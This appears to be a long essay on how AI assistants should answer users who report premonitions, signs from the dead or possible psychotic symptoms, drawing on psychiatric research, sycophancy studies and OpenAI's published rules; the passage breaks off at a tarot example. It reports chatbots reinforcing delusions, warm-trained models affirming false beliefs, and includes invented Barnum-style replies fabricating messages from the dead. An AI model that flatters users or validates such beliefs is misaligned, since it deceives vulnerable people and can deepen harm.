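These experiences carry some risk. *Psychotic experiences in the general population, a review* (Staines, Healy and colleagues, 2022) reports that they are transient in about 80% of people, but that adolescents who have them are about four times as likely as others to develop a psychotic disorder. If the risk for other adolescents were 1%, theirs would be 4%, and 96 of every 100 would never develop one.

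*Psychosis as a transdiagnostic and extended phenotype in the general population* (van Os and Reininghaus, 2016) states that most people with psychotic experiences have a non-psychotic disorder, usually a common one such as depression or anxiety. So an assistant shouldn't assume that a user who hears a voice is developing schizophrenia, but it should recognize that the user may need help with another condition.

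### People who hear voices and don't need care

A University of Queensland press release about McGrath's study, reposted by Neuroscience News as *Delusions and Hallucinations in General Population More Common Than Thought*, advises people not to worry about one or two such experiences but to seek help if they have them regularly. The advice is sensible, though some people have such experiences regularly for decades without becoming ill.

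*Clinical, socio-demographic and psychological characteristics in individuals with persistent psychotic experiences* (Peters, Ward and colleagues, 2016) compared 92 people who had such experiences with 84 patients who had psychotic disorders and 83 people with no psychotic experiences. The first group had had their experiences for 31 years on average, and 77% had heard voices at some time, compared with 88% of the patients. No one in the first group had ever sought help for the experiences, and the researchers judged that none of them had a "need for care".

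The researchers rated current symptoms from 0 (absent) to 5 (severe). The table gives the averages for some of them.

| Experience or belief | People without a need for care | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained touches or bodily sensations | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Thoughts that someone else has put into their mind | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Ordinary events that seem to refer to them | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Voices or other sounds | 1.4 | 2.8 |
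| Voices that comment on what they are doing | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Delusions of special power or importance | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Religious delusions | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Delusions that others mean them harm | 0.1 | 1.9 |

The two groups were fairly similar on some symptoms that sound alarming, such as feeling that somebody else is putting thoughts into one's mind. They differed much more on paranoia, which was almost absent in people without a need for care. Those people also had far fewer problems with motivation, emotional expression and concentration.

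The category that includes magical and precognitive experiences was more common in the people without a need for care than in the patients. A premonition by itself is therefore a poor sign of psychosis. The size of the difference may vary elsewhere, though, because the researchers recruited 82 of the 92 people without a need for care through specialist sources, mostly psychic and spiritualist groups.

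Half of the people without a need for care were married or lived with a partner, compared with 21% of the patients, and 70% were working or training, compared with 17%. They were about as satisfied with their lives as people who had no psychotic experiences. But they reported as much childhood trauma as the patients did, so less childhood trauma doesn't explain why they stayed well.

Some of these differences follow from how Peters and colleagues chose the groups. They excluded anyone whose experiences caused serious distress that wasn't being addressed, so the remaining people were bound to be less distressed than patients. Psychosis can also lead people to lose their jobs and relationships, so the study can't show that work or a partner protected anyone. It does show that a person can have frequent, vivid experiences for most of their life and still be well.

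### Threat, control and isolation

The same team (Peters, Ward and colleagues, 2017) then studied *appraisal*, meaning how a person interprets an experience, in *Clinical relevance of appraisals of persistent psychotic experiences in people*. They asked the patients and the people without a need for care, "How do you make sense of your experiences?" Among the patients, 46% blamed other people, compared with 8% of those without a need for care. The people without a need for care more often gave supernatural explanations (67%, compared with 35% of patients) and more often considered their experiences a normal part of life (80%, compared with 27%).

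The patients typically rated their experiences as fairly dangerous and hard to control, while the others rated them as harmless and mostly controllable. The groups didn't differ in whether they thought the cause lay outside themselves. Believing that a spirit is speaking therefore seems less worrying than believing that somebody is using the voice to cause harm.

The patients' experiences might simply have been more unpleasant, so the researchers tested this by giving everyone the same odd experiences. In one task, people memorised one of six playing cards on a screen. The computer then showed five cards without the chosen one, as if it had read their mind. All five were new cards that resembled the originals, but most people didn't notice the change.

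Participants rated how convincing they found several explanations of the trick, from 0 to 10. Threatening explanations, such as a conspiracy or a deliberate attempt to make them look stupid, averaged 2.5 among patients, 0.4 among people who had psychotic experiences but no need for care, and 0.6 among people with no psychotic experiences. Even the patients found harmless explanations more convincing. But 37% of patients thought the trick was part of their own continuing experiences, compared with 4% of the people without a need for care. Two other tasks gave similar results.

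These tasks make it less likely that the patients were only reacting to worse experiences, but Peters and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether threatening appraisals cause psychosis. Illness or real mistreatment could make people suspicious. In the 2016 study, the patients reported more discrimination during their lives than either other group.

The results also don't show that a paranormal explanation protects people, or that an assistant should supply one. Many of the people who explained their experiences supernaturally belonged to groups that accepted such experiences, and belonging to a group may have helped them more than the explanation did. A user who has the same belief but tells only a chatbot doesn't have that support.

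### When the only other believer is a chatbot

Psychiatric definitions of delusion generally make an exception for beliefs that are normal in a person's culture or religion. Without it, psychiatrists could diagnose a delusion in anyone with a religious belief they found implausible. The exception exists because people usually learn such beliefs from their families and communities, so holding one isn't evidence that their reasoning has gone wrong, whether or not the belief is true.

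Kamp and colleagues cite research in Hong Kong in which some Taoist mourners expected a dead relative to appear as an insect. A woman from this background who greets a moth as her father is doing what her community expects. A psychiatrist would have much more reason to worry about a woman who reached the same belief alone, after a week without sleep, and became certain that the moth was warning her about her neighbours.

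The exception for beliefs shared by a community doesn't cover everything a member adds to them. A spiritualist church may teach that the dead send messages, but its members could still be alarmed if one of them said the dead had chosen him to rule the country. Those members are useful because they knew the teaching before he had his revelation and can tell him that the revelation doesn't fit it.

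A chatbot's agreement with a user shouldn't count as a shared culture, even though it can make the chatbot seem like a second believer. The chatbot bases its reply largely on what the user has typed, and it might well agree with a different user who believed the opposite. There is also no community behind it that held the belief beforehand and could object when the user goes too far. If the user dislikes an answer, they can start a new conversation or tell the chatbot to behave differently.

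*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, *Nature Mental Health*, 2026) compares this situation to a *folie à deux*, in which two people share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. The paper argues that the danger comes from a combination of the chatbot's behaviour and the user's vulnerabilities. The chatbot tends to agree, adapts to the conversation and sounds confident. The user prefers evidence that supports what they already think, and may come to regard the chatbot as a friend. Each reply strengthens the belief, and the user's next message gives the chatbot more to agree with.

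Some people may be more susceptible to this cycle. People with psychosis tend to reach firm conclusions from very little evidence, so a few confident replies could affect them more. Lonely or socially anxious people may talk to a chatbot because it won't reject them, but then have fewer conversations with people who might doubt the belief. Dohnány and colleagues call the result a "single-person echo chamber".

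Dohnány and colleagues tested the idea in 300 simulated conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini. One played a worker whose team hadn't invited them to lunch, and the other played the chatbot. A more paranoid message from either side tended to make the other's next message more paranoid. This shows that the cycle can occur between two programs, but it is weak evidence about people, because no human took part, both sides used the same model, and the researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia. They describe much of their proposal as speculative and don't know how common the cycle is.

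Chatbots also make it harder to apply another part of the definition, that a delusion persists despite contrary evidence. A user who has heard nothing but agreement for three weeks may never have seen any. Their confidence could be a reasonable response to a misleading source, and might fall quickly once someone gives them a good reason to doubt it. The user's willingness to consider an ordinary explanation can therefore help an assistant judge whether the belief is a delusion.

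### Signs that should change a reply

The signs below come from the research and case reports, and nobody seems to have tested them as a checklist for chatbot conversations. The example messages are invented.

| Sign | What a user might write | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Rising certainty | "Last week I wondered if it was Dad. Now I know, and I won't discuss it." | Fixed conviction is part of the definition of a delusion |
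| Fear of others | "My neighbours are putting these dreams in my head." | Patients blamed other people far more often than people without a need for care did |
| A special mission | "The dead have chosen me to warn everyone." | Delusions of special importance were rare in people without a need for care |
| Commands | "The voice tells me what to do and I can't refuse." | The user has lost control and may act on an order |
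| Lost sleep | "I've been up for two nights working out the signs." | Insomnia and psychotic experiences each seem to make the other more likely |
| Withdrawal | "I've stopped seeing my sister. Only you understand." | The user is losing the people who could question the belief or notice that they are unwell |
| Plans to act | "I'm stopping my tablets tonight because he told me to." | The user could come to harm whether or not they are ill |

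Staines and colleagues cite the evidence on insomnia. The woman who used ChatGPT to look for her dead brother also lost sleep before both of her hospital stays, although she had other risk factors.

Most of these signs have innocent explanations when they occur alone. Newly bereaved people often sleep badly and avoid company, and a nightmare about a crash might frighten anyone. A spiritualist may have been certain about the afterlife for forty years. Several signs together are more worrying, especially if they are new or getting worse. An assistant that checks only the latest message could easily miss that a user has gone from wondering to being certain.

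Unlike other signs, a single command or plan to act may be enough to justify intervention. The assistant should consider what the person intends to do and how soon. Someone who plans to leave a flower where they saw a robin needs no intervention, but someone who plans to stop taking essential medicine does, even if they seem calm and have slept well.

### How often would a warning system be right?

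A company could also build an automatic system to flag users who may be psychotic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week show possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania. Mania is a state of abnormally high energy in which people often sleep very little and may have grand ideas about themselves.

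Suppose that exactly 0.07% of users really are in this state. Suppose also that a system detects 90% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. Among one million users:

1. There are 700 true cases. The system flags 630 and misses 70.
2. There are 999,300 other users. The system wrongly flags 1% of them, or 9,993.
3. It therefore flags 10,623 people, of whom 630 are true cases. That is about 6%.

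A flag from this system is strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.01, or 90. But about 94% of flags are still wrong because true cases are so rare. Lowering the false alarm rate makes a large difference, as the next table shows for the same million users.

| False alarms among other users | People wrongly flagged | Share of flagged users who are true cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,993 | 6% |
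| 0.1% | 999 | 39% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 86% |

The 90% and 1% are assumptions that don't describe OpenAI's system. If that system had flagged 1% of healthy users, OpenAI would have counted far more than 0.07%, unless it corrected for the errors. The 0.07% is an estimate of how many users show possible signs, and some of those users will be healthy. OpenAI warns that its figures may change considerably as its methods improve, and that even a very accurate test for a rare condition can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

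Existing questionnaires also flag many people wrongly, even when they screen for much more common conditions. Staines and colleagues describe a questionnaire about psychotic experiences that detected 74% of the people whose experiences a clinical interview confirmed, and correctly cleared 77% of the others. But the interview confirmed such experiences in only 27% of the people the questionnaire flagged.

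The calculation changes when the assistant knows more about the user. Suppose that 5% of users who are sleepless, frightened and convinced that they have a mission are true cases. The same system would then be right about 83% of those it flagged. This holds only if the system relies on other evidence. If it flagged them because of those same signs, counting the signs again would exaggerate the risk.

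An assistant shouldn't tell a user that they may be psychotic just because a system has flagged them, and especially not because they mentioned a premonition or a dead parent's voice. Many bereaved people already hide such experiences because they worry about their sanity or what others will think. Kamp and colleagues advise clinicians to reassure them that these experiences are common and not normally linked to mental illness. Automatically referring them to a psychiatrist would suggest that the experiences are a sign of illness.

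An assistant can recommend help without making a diagnosis. Someone who hasn't slept for three nights has a good reason to see a doctor, whatever they believe about their experience. Someone who is terrified or has stopped seeing friends could also benefit from talking to a professional or a person they trust. Many people wrongly flagged for psychosis may be depressed, anxious or grieving, so suggesting help for the problem they described could still be useful, and is less likely to insult them than suggesting help for a suspected delusion.

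The wording of a reply will remain a matter of judgement. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether particular replies to users in distress were desirable, they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. The right response is much clearer when somebody is in danger. If a user writes that her father's voice is telling her to join him tonight, the assistant should urge her to contact emergency services or a crisis line immediately and to get somebody to stay with her, without first trying to work out whether she is psychotic.

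## Should a reply correct, stay neutral or answer within the belief?

Most users who mention a dream or a sign are well and in no danger, so the assistant's main decision is how much to say about the cause. It could correct the paranormal explanation, stay neutral about it, answer within the belief, or acknowledge the experience and say how likely the explanation is. The last approach is the best default when someone asks "Was it real?" The others suit narrower requests, and each has a serious argument for it.

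### Correcting the explanation

A plain correction tells the user that their paranormal explanation is wrong, as in "Dreams can't foretell accidents, so this was a coincidence." This reply is hard to mistake for agreement, gives a usable answer to someone deciding whether to board a plane, and fits the evidence far better than telling the user they have a gift.

The example goes a little too far, though. The assistant can reasonably say that the dream almost certainly didn't foretell the accident, but it can't know that the match was pure luck. Perhaps the user had noticed that their cousin drove home exhausted every night, and dreamed about an accident because they were worried.

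Correcting a user's paranormal belief is paternalistic if they didn't ask what caused the experience. They are an adult, and the belief may comfort them. If a man wants help with a poem about the butterfly his late mother "sent", for example, the assistant should help him write a good poem, and it would be rude to add an explanation of probability. But when a user does ask what caused the experience, the assistant should answer candidly. Withholding the answer because they might not cope with it would be more paternalistic than giving it.

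Another complaint is that correction imposes a scientific outlook on people whose traditions teach that the dead do visit. An assistant can largely avoid this by saying that no reliable test has shown contact with the dead, without calling believers superstitious. It would also be condescending to assume that everyone from a tradition wants the traditional answer. The family in Chennai shared the guru's tradition but still found his talk of karma cruel.

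### Can a chatbot change someone's mind?

Arguing with a chatbot can weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories, according to a 2024 study by the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it, then discussed it with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. The effect sizes in the two experiments were 0.79 and 1.15, which are large by psychologists' standards. The results cast doubt on what many researchers used to think, which was that facts did little to change such beliefs because people held them to meet emotional or social needs.

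*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two more experiments, with 2,193 American adults, that changed one feature of the conversations at a time to find out why they worked. Participants rated a summary of their belief from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true) before and after the conversation. The analysis included only people who started at 50 or above. People selected for high ratings tend to give lower ones the second time anyway, so the second experiment had a comparison group who discussed something unrelated, such as cats and dogs.

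| Change to the conversation | Did the chatbot still reduce belief about as well? |
|---|---|
| The researchers told it to inform people rather than persuade them | Yes |
| Participants knew it would try to change their minds | Yes |
| The researchers presented the exchange as a debate | Yes |
| Its replies were about half as long | Yes |
| It sent one tailored message instead of having a conversation | Yes |
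| The researchers told it to persuade without facts or arguments | No, the effect was much smaller |

In the last version, the chatbot still told people that their theory was false, but it gave them no reason to change their mind. A flat "no" to someone who asks about a premonition has the same weakness. The other results suggest that an assistant doesn't have to hide its disagreement or win a long argument. A short message with good reasons may do as much as a conversation.

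No published experiment seems to have tested such conversations on belief in premonitions, spirits or psychic powers, and the results might be different. A chatbot can use public records to answer a claim about the Moon landings, but it has no record of a user's dreams. It can explain how often dreams match events by chance, but only the user knows how many of their dreams didn't come true. A sign from a dead parent may also matter more to someone than a theory about an assassination.

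The participants had signed up for a study, whereas an ordinary user who dislikes a reply can leave. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, a preprint by Steve Rathje and colleagues, suggests that many would. In three experiments, 3,285 people discussed political questions such as gun control with chatbots that agreed or disagreed with them. They preferred the agreeable chatbots and chose them when they could. They also considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. A user who gets a blunt correction may conclude that the assistant is biased and look for one that agrees.

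### Staying neutral

A neutral reply might say that some people believe in premonitions, that others attribute them to coincidence, and that the user must decide. Neutrality respects the user's right to make up their own mind, and it suits questions that evidence can't settle. If a user asks whether there is life after death, the assistant can explain what different religions and philosophers have said without endorsing any of them.

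A question about a particular sign, such as "Was that robin Dad?", assumes that the dead can visit, but it also involves a claim about one bird. The assistant can stay neutral about an afterlife and still point out that robins often sit on fences. A butterfly, a feather or a song on the radio could also have seemed like a sign that morning. Something like this was quite likely to happen whether or not the user's father was involved, so the robin is barely evidence that he visited.

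Neutrality also misleads users when the evidence is as lopsided as it is for precognition. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, tells assistants to emphasise the position with the strongest scientific support on factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, although it also forbids them to steer users towards an agenda of their own. It counts withholding something that would materially change the user's understanding as lying by omission. By that standard, an assistant deceives a worried user if it says only that opinions differ and withholds how badly precognition has done in tests.

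The rules also allow an assistant to explain that a practice has no factual support, but not to condemn the practice wholesale or try to persuade the user. The ban on persuasion probably makes corrections only slightly less effective, if at all, because in the experiments on conspiracy beliefs, a chatbot that only informed people changed their minds about as well as one that set out to persuade them.

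### Answering within a practice

Someone who asks what the Tower card means in tarot wants to know what tarot readers say about it, and an assistant can tell them without discussing whether tarot works. Most Americans who use astrology or tarot do so mainly for fun, so a warning in every reply would be tiresome. Singling out unfashionable traditions for warnings would also be unfair. One example in OpenAI's rules is about the jirga, a council of elders in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. A good reply describes what the council does, why people value it and what critics object to, without adding that modern courts should probably replace it.

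When an assistant answers within a belief, it explains the meaning of something it has no reason to believe in. Whether this deceives the user depends on what the user expects. OpenAI gives the example of a satirist who asks for invented government statistics. Supplying them isn't lying, because the satirist has no reason to expect the truth. Much the same applies to a user who asks for a playful horoscope.

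That expectation can change during a conversation. Some users would take "An upheaval is coming in your marriage" as part of the game, but someone wondering whether to leave her husband might not. If she then asks, "So should I leave him?", the assistant should stop the reading and say that the cards can't tell her.

An assistant also needs to know when a user has asked it to play a part. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that users can change a default such as truthfulness only by an explicit instruction, while the assistant may adapt its tone to what they seem to want. "Pretend to be a fortune-teller at a fair" is an explicit instruction. But an assistant breaks the rule if it gradually starts acting as a medium only because a user sounds convinced that the dead are speaking and seems to want one.

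Answering within the belief doesn't extend to private delusions. Tarot has books, teachers and fairly settled meanings that an assistant can report accurately. If a user believes that newsreaders can hear their thoughts, there is no practice to report on, so an assistant that answers within the belief has to make things up. Gemini 3 Pro did something like this when it urged Lee, a fictional patient, to take his medicine so that he could go on cataloguing glitches in the simulation. The advice was good, but Lee would have had less reason to follow it once he thought he had finished cataloguing.

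### Acknowledging the experience and giving a view of its cause

An assistant can also accept the user's experience and feelings, then say how likely their explanation is and why. After the crash dream, it could tell the user that anyone would be shaken, that the dream almost certainly didn't foretell the accident, and that people dream so often that some dreams match later events by chance. A user who asks "Was it real?" might mean the experience or the explanation, and this reply addresses both.

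Therapists who treat people with delusions take a similar approach. In cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis, the therapist doesn't tell the patient that a belief is mad, and doesn't pretend to share it either. They might proceed like this with a man who thinks his neighbours are sending him messages by banging on the wall:

1. The therapist asks what happened, when it happened and how he felt, and takes the distress seriously.
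2. They ask how certain he is, perhaps as a percentage, and what makes him think so.
3. They explain that many people have odd experiences, especially when they are short of sleep or under stress.
4. They work out other possible explanations together, such as old pipes or a neighbour putting up shelves.
5. They agree on a way to compare the explanations. He might write down every bang for a week, including those that don't seem to mean anything.

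The patient does much of the reasoning, so he doesn't have to give in to someone else's argument. If he asks whether the therapist believes him, the therapist can honestly say they believe he heard the banging and was frightened by it, but are not convinced about the messages.

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence recommends this therapy for people with psychosis, but the average benefit is modest. A 2014 meta-analysis by Sameer Jauhar and colleagues found an effect size of 0.25 on delusions, hallucinations and related symptoms. In trials where the assessors didn't know who had received the therapy, it was only 0.08. More focused versions may work better. In 2021 Daniel Freeman and colleagues reported a trial with 130 patients who had long-lasting delusions that others meant them harm. On a scale from 0 to 100, patients who received a therapy aimed at those delusions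 ended up about 11 points less convinced of them than patients who spent a similar amount of time in friendly conversation. The therapy also dealt with sleep and worry, so the improvement can't be attributed to discussing the evidence alone.

These treatments take months and involve trained people, so their results don't show that one reply from a chatbot would help a deluded user. For a healthy person with one striking dream, the method is mainly useful for disagreeing without starting a fight. The conspiracy experiments suggest that gentleness isn't essential for changing minds, because presenting the exchange as a debate didn't make it less persuasive. But an assistant has other reasons to be gentle with a bereaved person, and a user who feels humiliated may stop reading before the assistant explains why it disagrees.

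The third experiment by Rathje and colleagues bears on whether an assistant can sympathise with someone without strengthening their belief. Hedrih (2026) explains in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* that the researchers divided 1,183 people between chatbots that agreed with them and chatbots that disagreed. Some of the chatbots in each group gave facts, and others only validated or challenged the person's view. One-sided facts were the main reason people became more extreme and more certain, whereas validation was the main reason they enjoyed the conversation.

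This is encouraging because it suggests that kind words alone entrench a belief less than a stream of supporting examples does. It agrees with Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, in which the choice of examples seemed to matter more than praise. But the chatbots in Rathje's experiment validated political opinions, which is different from telling a grieving woman that her sadness makes sense. People in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues also became surer that they were in the right after a chatbot supported them in a quarrel. Together, these findings suggest that an assistant can be generous about feelings but should be careful about approving of the user's plans, and should never offer only the evidence on one side.

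A believer could object that "almost certainly not" assumes a scientific view of the world that the user doesn't share. The assistant should therefore give its reasons along with its verdict. A user who hears that dreams often match events by chance, and that large tests of precognition have failed, can weigh those facts for themselves. If they still think their dream was an exception, the assistant doesn't need to press the point.

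The approach can also become formulaic. A user who has read "That sounds really meaningful, but..." several times will expect the correction and may stop believing the sympathy. Sympathy is more convincing when it refers to something the user said, and it also has to be true. OpenAI forbids even white lies, and gives the example of a man who has cheated on his girlfriend and asks whether she will forgive him. The assistant may comfort him and suggest how to rebuild trust, but it may not promise that she will forgive him. By the same rule, it can acknowledge how much the robin plainly meant to a daughter, but it can't tell her that her father sent it.

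### What OpenAI tells its models to do

OpenAI's published rules come closest to this fourth approach. In October 2025 the company added a rule that an assistant should accept what a user feels but not endorse or build on an "ungrounded belief" that could cause them distress. This is one of its highest-ranking rules, and neither users nor businesses that build on its models can switch it off.

Two of OpenAI's examples concern a user who believes that television newsreaders can read their thoughts. In the first, the user shows no distress, and the recommended reply remarks that minds can find meaningful patterns in coincidences, then asks whether there have been times when the newsreaders said nothing related to the user's thoughts. This is an excellent question, and it would work just as well for dreams, because it leads the user to consider the times when nothing matched. However, the reply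 opens by saying that the user really seems to have "noticed a strong link" between their thoughts and the broadcasts, and a user who is already convinced could stop reading there.

In the second example, the user is becoming stressed and asks for reasons the newsreaders might be targeting them. OpenAI's preferred reply gives none, says such experiences can be a symptom of stress, and suggests talking to a clinician or somebody they trust. OpenAI marks down the question about misses here because it doesn't address the user's distress. A third user has gone two nights without sleep, feels close to universal truths and wants a flight to Iceland the next day. The assistant should encourage rest and a conversation with a professional or a loved one instead of looking up fares.

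The rule covers only beliefs that might cause distress. It may not cover a widow who is happy to think that a robin was her husband, in which case the assistant has to rely on the more general rules about honesty and sycophancy. Under those rules, the assistant shouldn't change the facts in a reply just because the user has revealed which answer they want.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a later update to the document, on 18 August 2026, clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. Requests about the paranormal often contain such premises. A user who asks "Dad sent me a robin, so what was he trying to say?" assumes that their father sent the bird, and an assistant that interprets the message accepts that assumption.

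These documents describe how OpenAI wants its models to behave, which is not always how they do behave. OpenAI says the rules usually describe behaviour it hopes to reach within about three months, and that training can lag behind the rules or teach a model something that conflicts with them.

### The user who feared aircraft

OpenAI's October 2025 post, which estimated how many users show signs of psychosis or mania, also includes a longer example. After many earlier messages, a user begs for help, writing that a vessel hovered over their house, that planes are targeting them, and that the aircraft are stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones.

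The model thanks the user and acknowledges that they are scared. It then states, "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." It says that something in the sky may still seem unexplained and that stress can make ordinary things feel hostile, and it offers a short calming exercise. Near the end, it suggests talking to a professional, a friend or a doctor, and gives an American crisis line number. It finishes by asking which part frightens the user most.

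The reply handles the user's claims well. It accepts the fear and doesn't dispute that the user saw something, but it firmly rejects the explanation and plainly denies that the aircraft are doing anything. It is much clearer than the first reply about the newsreaders, which suggested only that the links "might" be coincidences. It also tells the user that none of this means they are "crazy". ChatGPT gave almost the same reassurance to the woman who was looking for her dead brother, but then hinted that he was within reach.

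The reply is weaker as a response to an emergency. It runs to about 350 words, a lot for someone in a panic, and doesn't suggest talking to another person until more than 250 words in. It doesn't ask whether the user is alone, has slept or intends to do anything about the planes. Yet the user is terrified that others mean them harm, a fear that was rare among the people in Peters and colleagues' study who needed no care. The model also tells the user they are "paying very close attention", which could sound like praise for watching the sky. The reply should have advised the user much earlier to contact someone now, and made the invitation to keep talking to the chatbot less prominent.

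### How much did the models improve?

In the same post, OpenAI reports testing models on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations. An automatic grader judged that the updated GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted in 92% of them, compared with 27% for the version released that August.

Other measurements in the post show smaller improvements. OpenAI estimates that unsatisfactory replies to such conversations fell by 65% in actual use. Psychiatrists and psychologists who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found 39% fewer undesirable replies. The figures needn't match, because they cover different conversations and the clinicians used a different model for comparison. But OpenAI had the most control over the 92% figure, since it chose the conversations, wrote the standard and built the grader. The company warns that it picked cases likely to go wrong, so the 27% figure doesn't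 mean ChatGPT mishandled most conversations about mental health.

The 71% to 77% agreement among clinicians about which replies were desirable is also less impressive than it sounds, because two people will often agree by chance. If each clinician approves of half the replies, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and 74% agreement would give a kappa of 0.48, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If each approves of 80%, they would agree 68% of the time by chance, and the same 74% would give a kappa of only 0.19. OpenAI calls the agreement "fair". A high score from the automatic grader therefore can't mean that nearly all clinicians would approve of nearly all the replies.

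These results are also more than a year old, and OpenAI removed that generation of GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026. They show that a company can greatly change how a model responds to delusions when it tries to. The test wasn't designed to measure replies to ordinary questions about dreams and signs.

### Does a warmer model make more mistakes?

Acknowledging a user's feelings requires some warmth, and there is evidence that training a model to be warm can make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had chatbot replies from real conversations rewritten in a warmer style that was meant to keep the same content, then trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the results. They compared the original and warm versions of the models on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions,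 conspiracy theories and medicine.

The warm models made more mistakes, and the gap grew when the researchers added a personal remark or a mistaken belief to the question.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of emotion | 8.9 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
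| The question and a mistaken belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one example, a user says they have been feeling down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathises and tells them they are right. According to the abstract, errors increased by 10 to 30 points, but the average increase for plain questions was only 7.4.

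Something about the warm style probably caused the extra errors, rather than general damage from training. Apart from the smallest one, the warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold, concise replies instead, the models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower to 3 points higher. In an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) report that merely instructing a model to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

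The result doesn't prove that warm replies must be less honest. The researchers counted "validating language" as part of warmth, so the models may have learned to validate beliefs along with feelings. Developers could instead train a model on replies that are kind about the feeling and accurate about the facts. GPT-5.5 seems to have given roughly this kind of reply in the tests by Aquilina and colleagues.

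Still, the warm models did especially badly on messages that combine sadness with a belief, such as one from a grieving user who already thinks the robin was her father. Developers could check for this by asking a model about the same robin twice, once mentioning the funeral and once leaving it out. The two replies should give the same account of the robin, with different degrees of sympathy.

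## What would good replies to common cases say?

A good reply to someone who reports an unusual experience can be very short. How much it should say about the cause depends on what the person asked and what they are about to do. The user messages and replies below are invented. In the Barnum-style replies, italics mark the vague or flattering phrases.

### A dream about a crash

A user writes, "On Tuesday night I dreamed about a car crash, and on Wednesday my cousin was in one. He's fine, but I can't stop shaking. Was my dream real?" A Barnum-style reply might be:

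> *You're clearly a very sensitive person*, and *some part of you sensed that something was wrong*. Dreams like this often come *when we most need them*. *Trust what you felt*, and pay attention, because *there may be more to come*.

Most people would describe themselves as sensitive. "Something was wrong" fits any bad news, and "there may be more to come" can never be proved false because it has no date. The reply doesn't mention precognition, but the user will probably take it as confirmation, and "pay attention" encourages them to look for another match.

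A better reply would be:

> What a horrible thing to hear the morning after a dream like that. It's a relief that your cousin is fine. I don't doubt you had the dream, but it almost certainly didn't foretell the crash. People dream so much that some dreams are bound to match something that happens soon after. Had you been worried about him, or about his driving?

This reply accepts that the user had the dream and is shocked, but not the paranormal explanation, so it avoids a vague "I believe you". It gives the result of the coincidence calculation in one sentence, without the numbers, because someone who is shaking doesn't need them. The assistant can supply them if the user wants to know more.

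The question could uncover an ordinary link between the dream and the accident that the assistant couldn't otherwise know about. Asking about other dreams that came true would only encourage the user to look for more matches.

The user might answer that it can't have been chance, because the car in the dream was red, like their cousin's. The assistant could then ask whether they wrote the dream down or told anyone about it before they heard the news. If they didn't, it can point out that they may have added the colour to the memory later. If they did, the match is closer than it first seemed, and the assistant should admit that it is a striking coincidence.

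A model should answer more quickly when a user has dreamed about something that hasn't happened yet. If a user asks, "I dreamed my flight on Friday went down. Should I still go?", the model should start with "You don't need to cancel because of the dream, which isn't evidence about Friday's flight." It can then ask whether flying usually makes them nervous.

### A robin at the window

Another user writes, "Mum died in March. This morning I was making tea in her old pot and a robin came right up to the window and looked at me. I know it was her." A Barnum-style reply might be:

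> *Your mother is always with you.* Robins appear *when loved ones are near*, and she came to tell you that *she's at peace* and *so proud of the person you've become*. *She has more to tell you* if you keep watching.

Suppose the assistant tells a grieving user that her dead mother is proud of her. A medium could say the same to a hall full of mourners, and most of them would find something in it. Worse, the assistant has made up a message from a dead woman. If the user and her mother had fallen out, she might badly want to hear that her mother was proud of her, and the assistant has no idea whether that was true.

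A better reply would be:

> I'm sorry about your mum. You had her teapot in your hands when the robin came, so of course you thought of her. What was she like first thing in the morning?

The reply leaves out the cause because the user didn't ask about it, isn't basing any plans on it, and wouldn't be helped by an explanation of how robins behave. Mentioning the teapot makes the sympathy specific, and it isn't cold reading because the detail isn't presented as the model's discovery. The question is about the mother herself because "What do you think she was trying to say?" would imply that she had sent the bird.

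The user may take this silence as approval, since Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies that way. The reply limits the harm by saying only that she thought of her mother, which is true. But if she added that she was refusing to sell the house until the robin came back, the assistant should bring up the cause without waiting for her to ask.

Suppose she then asks, "Do you think it was really her?" The assistant should answer:

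> I don't think it was. Robins often come close to people's windows, and there's no good evidence that someone who has died can send one. Whether any part of her lives on is a much bigger question, and a robin can't settle it either way. You miss her, and it makes sense that the robin brought her to mind.

"I don't think it was" is gentler than "almost certainly not", but it is still a no. If the assistant went back to the teapot instead of answering, she might take that as a yes, or decide that it thought she couldn't cope with the answer. She also has more reason to value kind words from an assistant that doesn't agree with everything she says.

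A bereaved user who feels that someone she has lost is near might ask, "Am I going mad?" The reply should tell her that many bereaved people have this feeling and that it is not normally a sign of illness.

If a user sees a robin as a sign from her late mother, an assistant shouldn't suggest testing the sign, for example by asking her mother to send another robin by Friday. If no robin came, the user might feel that her mother had abandoned her.

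### Tarot for fun, and tarot before resigning

A third user writes, "Pull me three tarot cards for the weekend, just for fun!" The assistant can simply play along:

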